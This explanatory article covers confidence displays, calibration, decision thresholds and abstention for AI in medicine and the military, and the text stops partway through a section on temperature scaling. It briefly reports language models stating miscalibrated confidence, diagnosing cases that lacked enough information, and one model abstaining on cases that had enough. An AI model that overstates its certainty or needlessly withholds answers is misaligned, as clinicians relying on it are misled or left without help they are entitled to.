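# Showing a System's Uncertainty to the People Who Act on It: Confidence Displays in Medicine and the Military

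## What a confidence display is, and why medicine and the military want one

A confidence display is any number, word, mark or picture that shows people how likely an automated system's answer is to be right. Hospitals and armed forces now use software that labels X-rays, flags patients at risk, and picks out vehicles and buildings in surveillance images. A person usually decides what happens next, and the display is meant to help them judge when to accept the software's answer and when to look further.

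Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray, draws a box near the top of one lung and prints "collapsed lung, 87%". A radiologist must then decide whether to treat the patient, order a more detailed scan or overrule the software. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) describes a similar display in an emergency department in Mardin, Türkiye. A program named hChestXR puts a coloured box, the label "Pneumothorax" (the medical term for a collapsed lung) and a score from 1 to 100 on the doctor's screen. A small collapse is easy to overlook, and a patient who goes home with one can deteriorate quickly.

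The radiologist here is the operator, the person who sees the system's output and decides what to do. The 87% is the system's confidence, its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If that estimate is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 images that carry it show a real collapsed lung and 13 do not. Following the software on one of the 13 is over-reliance, and rejecting it on one of the 87 is under-reliance. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found that the military group was less prone to automation bias, and that correcting either automation bias or distrust does not automatically correct the other.

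The missing 13 points can have two sources. The film may be hard to read because a rib shadow lies across the thin line at the lung's edge, and more training images would not make the line visible. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise or chance in the case itself. Or the film may be unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because the hospital uses a different machine. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, so more or better data could reduce it. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) give a military example in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*. If an enemy vehicle appears in a camouflage pattern absent from the model's training images, a well-built classifier should report high epistemic uncertainty so that the analyst does not trust the label.

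A single score such as "87%" doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, point out that most clinical systems combine the two in one score, although each calls for a different response. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, the doctor has to manage a risk that more training for the model won't remove, though new evidence about the patient may help, as when a CT scan settles an ambiguous X-ray. If it is epistemic, the doctor should collect more data, consult a colleague or keep the software out of the decision. Hekler and Buettner add that the coloured maps meant to show doctors which parts of an image need care often reflect gaps in the training data, which doctors then mistake for signs of a medically difficult case.

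### The argument for showing confidence

The case for printing "87%" beside the words "collapsed lung" rests on five premises:

1. Overall accuracy does not tell the operator which case is wrong.
2. The system's confidence does carry that information, because it is lower on the cases the system gets wrong.
3. The operator knows things that the model has no access to.
4. The operator can act differently on doubtful cases.
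5. The operator will read the display correctly and use it.

The argument for showing confidence depends on three conditions. Confidence must tend to be lower when the system is wrong, or it will mislead the operator. The operator must be able to do something other than follow the system, or the number is of no use to them. The operator must also have knowledge of their own to add. Otherwise the software could apply a fixed rule, such as sending every score below 90 for a scan, and nobody would need to see the score.

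A system's overall accuracy does not help a doctor identify which of its answers are wrong, as the Mardin data show. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared hChestXR with one emergency physician on 920 patients, all of whom had a CT scan within four hours of the X-ray. The software was right about whether the patient had a collapsed lung in 99.1% of cases. But only 65 patients had one, so a program that answered "no" every time would have been right in 92.9% of cases. The software missed six of the 65.

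This product's confidence score would not have helped, because the product marks an image only when the score is above 50. The doctor sees a missed collapse as an unmarked film with no score. Damar and Yaman could not obtain the lower scores either, so it is unclear whether the six missed collapses scored just below 50 or far below it. Scores in the forties would mean that the confidence had good discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but that the display left out that information. Scores near zero would mean that there was no warning to show.

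The same study gives some support to the claim that the operator has something to add. The physician caught five of the six collapses that the software missed, using only the image, and a treating doctor would also have the patient's history and symptoms. But the same physician missed 32 of the 65, so deferring to the human whenever the two disagree would be a poor policy. Tomsett and colleagues give an example of the kind of knowledge that should count. An analyst sees that a model has identified a vehicle by its camouflage, knows that the enemy paints several kinds of vehicle in the same patterns, and concludes that the label may be wrong.

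An operator who relies on the same outdated source as the system has no such advantage. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The opening strikes relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, but press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people, and notes that reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

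People can most easily act differently on a doubtful case when they have a readily available third option between accepting and rejecting. For a chest X-ray, that option is a CT scan. Cırıl and colleagues showed 231 physicians 20 X-rays, first plain and then with the software's marks. On the subtle collapses, the physicians had at first answered "no" 339 times; after seeing the marks, they chose to order a scan in 211 of those cases (62.2%). The result shows that doctors will take the third option when something prompts them. It is little evidence of the confidence number's own effect, because the marks also included a box and a label, and the study didn't test bad advice, because every output was correct. At Minab, the third option was to compare recent satellite photographs with older ones, which would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance. The military experts who spoke to Semafor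 could not say whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

The premise that people will read and use the display may be the weakest. According to Hekler and Buettner, clinicians often struggle to interpret uncertainty information and may ignore it; one physician may consider a score of 0.7 reliable enough while another does not. Even a message that needs no interpretation can go unused. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". Those alerts concerned the age of the data rather than a model's confidence, but they too were meant to show officials a reason for doubt.

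### How the two settings differ

Doctors and soldiers face the same basic problem, but a display that works for one may fail the other because their settings differ in how much time the operator has, how soon anyone learns the correct answer, how good the data are, and whether anyone is trying to fool the system.

The time available to check a system's output varies within each field as well as between them. In the Mardin emergency department, the software reported a median of 4 minutes after the X-ray and the CT scan followed a median of 73 minutes after the X-ray, so a doctor there has time to look again at a doubtful image. Hekler and Buettner note that emergency doctors may have to accept more uncertainty than colleagues planning an elective procedure, who can wait. Military software has greatly shortened the interval. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000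 targets* reports that passing a target digitally from one unit to another took 743 minutes in a 2020 exercise and later took less than one. In Iran, by O'Connor's account, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so that is not the time anyone had to review a given target, but Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the review windows were "exceedingly small". Some of this haste is a matter of choice, since the Minab site had been in the database for more than ten years.

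Nobody can check calibration without feedback. To learn whether answers marked 87% are right 87% of the time, someone has to find out which were right. In medicine, this is often possible. The Mardin CT reports took a median of 146 minutes, soon enough for a doctor to learn from a mistake on the same shift. But Damar and Yaman included only patients who had a scan. When a doctor trusts a clean film and sends the patient home without a scan, the department may never find out whether the doctor was right.

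In war the gap is far wider. AP (2026) found no final accounting of the Minab strike more than 120 days later, although one of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an older case that remains unresolved. One night in 2019, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near a US raid in Barisha, Syria. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Without agreement on who the men were, nobody can count the detection as a hit or a miss when measuring the system's reliability. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor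 that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-supported operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

Both fields have a data quality problem called dataset shift, in which the cases a model is used on differ from those it was built and tested on. Hospitals differ in their equipment, procedures and patients, and even a careful local test leaves gaps. Damar and Yaman excluded X-rays taken with portable machines, so their results do not cover patients too ill to leave their beds. But a hospital can at least collect and label its own cases over months. Tomsett and colleagues consider military coalitions that several countries assemble at short notice, with models trained on data from earlier operations. Conditions change as the fighting goes on, and nobody has time to label enough new data for retraining. Networks are slow and unreliable, so the AI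 services an analyst can reach change from hour to hour, and some may belong to an ally and be wholly unfamiliar. The Mardin doctors had worked with hChestXR for about a year and a half and could form a view of how it behaved, while a coalition analyst may have only the display to go on.

The biggest difference between the two fields is that the military faces an enemy with every reason to deceive the system, by repainting vehicles or corrupting the data a classifier receives, whereas a disease does not change its appearance in response to a hospital's software. Such deception undermines a confidence figure in a way that ordinary noise does not, because the enemy looks for inputs on which the system is confident and wrong. Good calibration in the past therefore offers little protection against a new method of deception.

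### Why more trust is the wrong aim

It is a mistake to present a confidence display as a way to make people trust AI, as developers sometimes do. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review of research on how people work with automated machinery, Lee and See explain why by distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect it.

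People can trust automation too much or too little, so increasing their trust does not always help. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

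Lee and See instead want trust that matches what the automation can do. They also call this match calibration, but here the word describes the person's attitude, not the system's percentages. A good match on average is not enough, because a radiologist who gives hChestXR 99% trust on collapsed lung for every image has the average right and will still accept each of its misses. So Lee and See also require that trust rise and fall by about as much as the system's capability does (resolution) and that it follow changes from one moment to the next (temporal specificity). A confidence display is meant to supply both, one case at a time. Lee and See even allow that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if its operators can tell when to believe it.

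Features that don't make a system more reliable can also easily raise people's trust in it. Lee and See cite experiments on target detection in which more realistic imagery increased people's trust in the system's cues and their reliance on them, and another in which pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Their guidance for designers therefore begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

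A display's popularity is weak evidence that it works. The physicians in the study by Cırıl and colleagues rated the software's usefulness at 8.1 out of 10 just after seeing it handle 20 images without error. To test whether the physicians relied on the software as much as its accuracy justified, researchers would have to include images it gets wrong, then count both the errors the physicians caught and the correct answers they rejected.

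## Working out which decision the display must serve

A 6% chance of cancer is reason enough to call a woman back for more tests, but the same chance that a vehicle is hostile is no reason to fire on it, because the operators have different options and their mistakes have different consequences. A designer needs to work out those options and consequences before choosing what to put on the screen.

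*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such choices using statistical decision theory. Each choice involves a state of the world that the operator doesn't know (the woman has cancer or she doesn't), a set of actions, and a loss for each combination of action and state. The best action is the one with the smallest average loss, given the probability of each state. A model's confidence supplies only the probabilities, so the people who do the work and the people who live with the results have to specify the actions and losses.

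### The decision threshold

A radiologist must either recall a woman after a screening mammogram or tell her that all is well. Let p be the probability that she has cancer. Let C_fp be the harm from a needless recall (a false positive), which includes anxiety, time and tests. Let C_fn be the harm from a missed cancer (a false negative), which delays treatment. Both are the extra harm compared with the right decision.

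Recalling her does this extra harm only if she is healthy, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Sending her home does it only if she has cancer, so the average cost is p × C_fn. Recall is therefore the better choice when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on how bad a missed cancer is relative to a needless recall, so the people setting it have to judge how many needless recalls would be as bad as one missed cancer, but don't have to put an absolute value on either. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

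Suppose the screen reads "94% confident: no cancer". That leaves a 6% chance of cancer, which is above the threshold, so the radiologist should recall the patient. If it reads "96% confident: no cancer", the chance is 4% and she can go home. Both messages sound reassuring, and neither shows that the right action changes at 95.2%.

For a military strike, by contrast, acting wrongly may be worse than failing to act. A commander who considers hitting civilians 20 times as bad as letting a real target go has a threshold of 20/21, or about 95%, so a label that reads "missile launcher, 94%" is not enough to fire on.

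People who can't say how many times worse one error is than the other can often say at what risk they would act, and the ratio can be calculated from that risk. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man might set his threshold at 10%.

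When people disagree about how much risk justifies acting, a designer can use a range of thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tissue tests. At 5% a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% about 2.3 times as much. Everyone whose threshold is within that range would refer a sample with a 50% risk and not one with a 2% risk. They would disagree only about samples with risks between 5% and 30%, so the display must be accurate for those.

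A threshold can also commit a hospital to weighing missed cases against false alarms in a way that nobody chose. If hChestXR's scores were calibrated probabilities, its cut-off of 50 would suit only a department that thought a missed collapsed lung was no worse than an unneeded CT scan.

### Why confidence in the top answer can mislead

The radiologist can get the chance of cancer by subtracting the displayed figure from 100 only when there are two possible answers. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs that patients send in. Even if psoriasis is the more likely diagnosis, they note, the doctor may do better to follow up as if the patient had melanoma, because delaying treatment for melanoma does so much harm.

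If a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is again 4.8%. For one patient, the screen shows "psoriasis, 90%", and the model has put 8% on melanoma and 2% on eczema. For another, it shows "psoriasis, 60%", with 38% on eczema and 2% on melanoma. The doctor should refer the first patient but not the second. A doctor who saw only the top answer and referred patients when confidence was low would make the wrong decision for both. The display should show the probability of melanoma even when it isn't the top diagnosis, because the referral depends on it.

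Even the right probability reflects only the information the model used. Hullman and colleagues point out that an expert with other relevant information can make a worse decision by trusting a calibrated figure. Suppose a model puts a woman's chance of cancer at 3% from a mammogram alone, and she then mentions a lump. If such lumps are four times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, among those with similar mammograms, her chance is about 11% and she needs a recall. But if the model had already taken the lump into account, a radiologist who raises the figure counts it twice. The operator therefore needs to know what information the model used.

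### When a display cannot help

A display can improve a decision only if at least one of its possible readings would change what the operator does. Decision theorists measure the improvement as the value of information, which is the average loss from the best single action without the display minus the average loss from taking the best action for each reading.

For example, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. A needless recall counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 20. Without a display, each woman's risk is 1%, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the best single policy is to recall nobody. The total harm is then 10 × 20 = 200. A display shows 8% for 100 of the women and about 0.2% for the other 900. It is well calibrated because 8 of the 100 have cancer and 2 of the 900 do. The radiologist recalls the 100, which leads to 92 needless recalls and 2 missed cancers.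 The total harm is 92 + 40 = 132, which is 68 less than without the display.

A different display shows 4% for 100 women and about 0.7% for the rest. It is also well calibrated, with 4 cancers in the smaller group and 6 in the larger, and it separates higher from lower risk. But it is no use for this decision, however well it is drawn, because neither figure reaches the 4.8% threshold for recall. The radiologist still recalls nobody, and the loss is still 200.

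A confidence display also can't change an action that a rule has already fixed. If a hospital gives every patient with a serious chest injury a CT scan, a confidence score on the X-ray can't affect who gets one. It might still help staff decide whom to scan first, but that is a separate decision with its own consequences and threshold.

The calculation also shows how much detail is worth displaying. With a threshold of 4.8%, the difference between 4% and 6% matters a great deal, but the difference between 40% and 60% matters only if some other action, such as a same-day biopsy, becomes worthwhile between them. The result is an upper limit, because it assumes the operator always makes the best use of the figure.

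### Abstention and what it costs

Most operators have more options than acting or not acting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test first. The choice depends on two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the higher one. Between them, the test is worth its risks.

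A hospital can work out in the same way which mammograms are worth a second reading. Suppose that a second reading is a tenth as burdensome as a needless recall and always gives the right answer. It is then better than sending the woman home if her risk is above 0.5%, and better than recalling her immediately if her risk is below 90%. Real second readers make mistakes, which narrows this range. A greater burden also narrows it, and if a second reading is more than about 95% as burdensome as a needless recall, no mammogram is worth reading twice.

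The software can apply such a band itself, so the operator never has to compare a figure with a threshold. It answers when its uncertainty is low and otherwise passes the case to a person. Developers set the uncertainty limit using cases whose true answers they know. They rank these cases by uncertainty, try a series of limits, and count how many cases the system would pass to a person at each limit and how many errors would remain among the cases it answers. They should then check the chosen limit on fresh cases, since it will tend to look best on the cases they used to choose it.

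Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands did this with 41,469 past mammograms, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They chose their limits on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The software decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest, as they do for every mammogram in standard practice. The software handled 38% of the mammograms, which would have left radiologists with most of their usual reading. The recall and cancer detection rates barely changed.

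The software would also have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom suggested that radiologists might check those as well. With about 24 recalls per 1,000 mammograms, that would add only four or five mammograms per 1,000 to their work, and it would spare some women a needless recall.

The workload depends heavily on where the limit falls and how good the model is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 1,000 brain scans and made 34 errors. Its abstention rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of which were errors. Reviewing those 18 would take very little extra work and cover about a third of the errors, but the other 22 errors would have reached the doctor as ordinary answers.

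At the other extreme, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract under a change in resolution. Accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when the model answered only the quarter of cases it was most certain about and left the rest to experts. Even in that quarter, it missed 39% of the abnormal cases. The gain came mainly from recognising normal images. A developer who sets the certainty limit by accuracy alone is treating a missed abnormality and a false alarm as equally bad.

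A system can also abstain on part of a case. *AdURA-Net* (Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a chest X-ray model that can give a firm answer on one disease and abstain on another in the same image. For each of five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, one part of the network predicts whether the condition is present, and another estimates how much evidence there is for and against it. If the total evidence is too low, the uncertainty exceeds a limit of 0.4 and the model replaces its prediction with "uncertain".

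The model's firm answers were right 95.28% of the time. However, it flagged only 46.75% of the findings labelled "uncertain" in the dataset and gave firm answers on the rest. It is hard to know how worrying this is, because about 73% of the labels in the validation images were "uncertain", which suggests that the label covers far more than the images a radiologist found hard to read. Because the label is so common, the model still withheld roughly a third of all answers, or more. Roy and Bhattacharya also apply the same 0.4 limit to all five conditions, although missing one condition may do much more harm than missing another.

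### What people do when the system abstains

Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by assuming that a doctor who gets no answer from the software will decide just as well as a doctor who never had the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found that it isn't quite true.

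The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or some combination. They handled three patients alone and then six with a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100. Three of those six patients had at least one score that the researchers had picked out as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One group of clinicians saw those scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place.

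For these conditions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone, 50% when they saw the bad scores and 55% when the model abstained. Abstention removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time alone, 41% with the bad scores and 42% with abstention. Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians may have taken abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in the group had first confirmed that it did not mean this.

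This test favored abstention because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which answers to withhold, whereas a real system has to estimate which of its answers are wrong. The harm was a rise in undertreatment, which may be the worse error in these patients. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before showed almost no such rise. Practice may help, but these clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with software may not be the reason.

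A hospital that plans to use abstention should therefore count the errors people make on cases where the software abstains, as well as the errors the software avoids by abstaining. It could also try a message that gives the doctor something to do, such as "not assessed: check for heart failure", though Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a message.

### Asking, and choosing who gets the case

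Sometimes the system is uncertain because it lacks a fact that the patient could supply. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore separates asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. Answering a question may take the patient a few seconds, whereas a handover takes up a clinician's time, and the clinician may then have to ask the same question.

A language model that is allowed to abstain may not abstain on the right cases. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases that experts had sorted by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. Even with explicit permission to abstain, most of the models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that lacked enough information, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of those cases, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that did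 contain enough information. Both are small models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. A hospital would still need to measure both kinds of mistake before relying on a model to decide when to abstain.

When a case goes to a person, the choice of person matters. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that starts from a prediction set, a list of the answers that remain plausible at a chosen error rate. The system accepts the answer if only one remains. If several remain, it sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart, so a case that could be a mole or a melanoma might go to a specialist in moles. A lower error rate makes the lists longer and sends more cases to the experts. The method worked well on skin images, but the experts were simulated and could not get tired or fall behind, so a clinic would have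 to find out how many cases its own staff can take.

### Safe defaults

If an action does little harm even when it is unnecessary, operators can take it whenever the system is too uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes this for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. It shows operators a map of the expected concentrations and another of the forecast's uncertainty.

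They advise operators who see high uncertainty to trigger a safety barrier rather than wait. The barrier might be a slower fuelling rate, more ventilation or water sprinklers. The AI recommends barriers but never triggers one. A separate shutdown system with no AI in it closes the valves automatically if the sensors detect enough hydrogen to burn, about 4% of the air.

The default makes sense because slower fuelling does so much less harm than an explosion. The separate shutdown is just as important, because the model badly underestimated leaks of more than 1 gram per second, which were rare in its training data. These are the most dangerous leaks, and an operator who trusted the forecast might wait too long. Flehmig and colleagues tested their forecasts on experiments and simulations of leaks in a 5.8-metre channel, so we don't yet know how well the system would work on a ship with operators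 under pressure.

Troops who are unsure about a parked lorry can usually hold fire and keep watching it, but some decisions have no safe default. A crew facing what may be an incoming missile could be killed if they hold fire and could bring down an airliner if they shoot. In that case, the designer can't avoid comparing the harm from each mistake by telling the operator to be careful.

### Questions to answer before drawing anything

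1. Who will act on the system's output, and what can they do besides accept or reject it?
2. How many needless actions would be as bad as one failure to act, and who has agreed to that figure?
3. Which probability does the action depend on, and at what value should the action change?
4. Which values could the display show that would lead the operator to do something different?
5. What will the operator know that the model doesn't, and how will the operator find out what the model has already taken into account?
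6. If the system abstains, who gets the case, how many such cases can that person handle in a shift, and what mistakes do people make on them?
7. Is there an action that is safe when uncertainty is high, and will it still protect people if the uncertainty estimate is wrong?

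## Getting a confidence figure that can be believed

The rule "recall every woman whose risk is above 4.8%" works only if the risk figures are about right. If the screen shows 3% for a group of women when 8% of them have cancer, a radiologist who follows the rule will send them all home. So the developer has to produce the figures and compare them with actual outcomes before anyone decides how to display them.

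### How a classifier produces the figure

Most image classifiers are neural networks whose last layer gives one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A formula called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For logits z_1 to z_k,

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k)).

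Suppose a network gives a logit of 3 for "collapsed lung" and 1 for "normal". Then e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, so the softmax value for "collapsed lung" is 20.1/22.8, or 88%. Hullman and colleagues point out that nothing in the formula makes this value match how often the network is right, even though it looks like a probability. A network with too little training data can give 88% to answers that are right 70% of the time.

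Softmax values can also be very high for images unlike any in the training data. A simple classifier draws a boundary between "collapsed" and "normal", and the gap between the logits grows with an image's distance from that boundary. A strange image three times as far from the boundary as an image with a gap of 2 would have a gap of 6, which softmax turns into 99.8%.

Developers can get a warning of such cases by training several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points. If five networks give "collapsed lung" 85%, 86%, 88%, 90% and 91%, the average is 88%. If they give 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 50%, the average is also 88%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computing to train and run as one network.

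Monte Carlo dropout gets varied answers from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. If developers leave it on afterwards and run the same X-ray through the network 50 times, they get 50 slightly different answers and can measure the spread.

Ensembles and dropout are both rough substitutes for a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over the weights that fit the training data, instead of a single value for each weight, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large network, and Hekler and Buettner note that even the standard approximations need more computing power than many clinics have.

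Another approach is to measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, using a model that sorts tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, into low and high risk. The model uses two measurements from a CT scan, the tumour's roundness and its brightness, so each patient can be plotted as a point on a graph. The uncertainty score for a label is D × D/a, where D is the distance to the nearest training patient with that label and a is the distance to the nearest one without it. A tumour 0.2 from the nearest high-risk patient and 0.8 from the nearest low-risk one scores 0.05 for "high risk". A tumour 0.5 from both scores 0.5 for either label, which means the model is less certain about it.

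This score has a flaw, which its designers acknowledge. A tumour 2 units from the nearest high-risk patient and 16 from the nearest low-risk one is far from every patient in the data, but it scores 0.25, so it seems safer to classify than the tumour halfway between the groups. Distance also depends on what the model measures, so a tumour of ordinary roundness and brightness will look familiar however unusual the patient is in other ways.

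### How to get a figure from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each, though users normally see only the text. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter the model chooses can serve as its confidence. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives its most common answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

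In a test of nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*). The test used the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability, and for Llama 3.1-70b it was 0.58 and 0.84. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80%, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. The models date from 2024, and the test left out Claude and Gemini because their makers did not give access to token probabilities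 at the time.

Even a developer with access to token probabilities can measure them in a way that makes them much less informative. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five small open models and recalculated the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70 on the same answers, so either measure could look better depending on the prompt. Developers should therefore use the original prompt and report that they did.

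Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't show that they are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, asking each one 50 times. The model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better when prompted to reason step by step, with 28% wrong at the same level of agreement. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models would get more of these questions right, but agreement would still not reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

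Stated confidence has become much better calibrated in some recent models but not in others. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5's stated confidence averaged 14.9%, and it was right 16.9% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's averaged 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that, on questions that require searching for evidence, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98% but it was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated.

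None of these are clinical or military tasks. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* studied a closer setting, radiology explanations for patients, and found almost no correlation (0.124 at most) between older chatbots' stated certainty and their accuracy. Results vary too much between tasks to carry over, so a hospital that wants to display a model's stated confidence will have to test that model on the kind of questions it will answer there.

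### Measuring calibration

Written formally, calibration means that

P(the answer is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

Hullman and colleagues give a stricter version of calibration for models that choose among several answers. It requires the probability of every possible answer to be calibrated, not just that of the top one. A doctor who refers patients with at least a 4.8% chance of melanoma needs this version, because the model may rank melanoma second.

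Few cases have exactly the same confidence, so developers group similar cases into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|.

Here N is the total number of cases and n_m the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a system reads 1,000 X-rays:

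| Cases | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 80% | 72% | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.025 + 0.024 + 0 = 0.049, so the confidence is off by 4.9 percentage points on average. Even an average gap this small can matter. A doctor who sees 95% confidence on each of 500 X-rays should expect 25 errors, but the system makes 50.

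A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. The horizontal axis is confidence, the vertical axis is the share of answers that were right, and a diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The X-ray system has a point at 95% across and 90% up, another at 80% and 72%, and a third on the diagonal at 60%. The system is overconfident where points fall below the line and underconfident where they fall above it. The diagram should also show how many cases each point represents, since a point far from the line matters little if it represents only three patients.

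Chance alone can produce a gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy. If a system is truly right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 1.3 points on 500 cases and about 4 points on 50. The 5-point gap in the table, measured on 500 cases, is therefore good evidence of overconfidence, but the same gap on 50 cases would be weak evidence.

The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Suppose 100 answers have 82% confidence and 90 are right, while another 100 have 88% confidence and 80 are right. A single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero. Separate bins show that each group is off by 8 points and that the more confident answers are less reliable. Anyone who reports an ECE should include the bins and the diagram.

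### Correcting the figure with temperature scaling

Operators may learn to discount an overconfident system, but it is easier to correct the figure before they see it. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.

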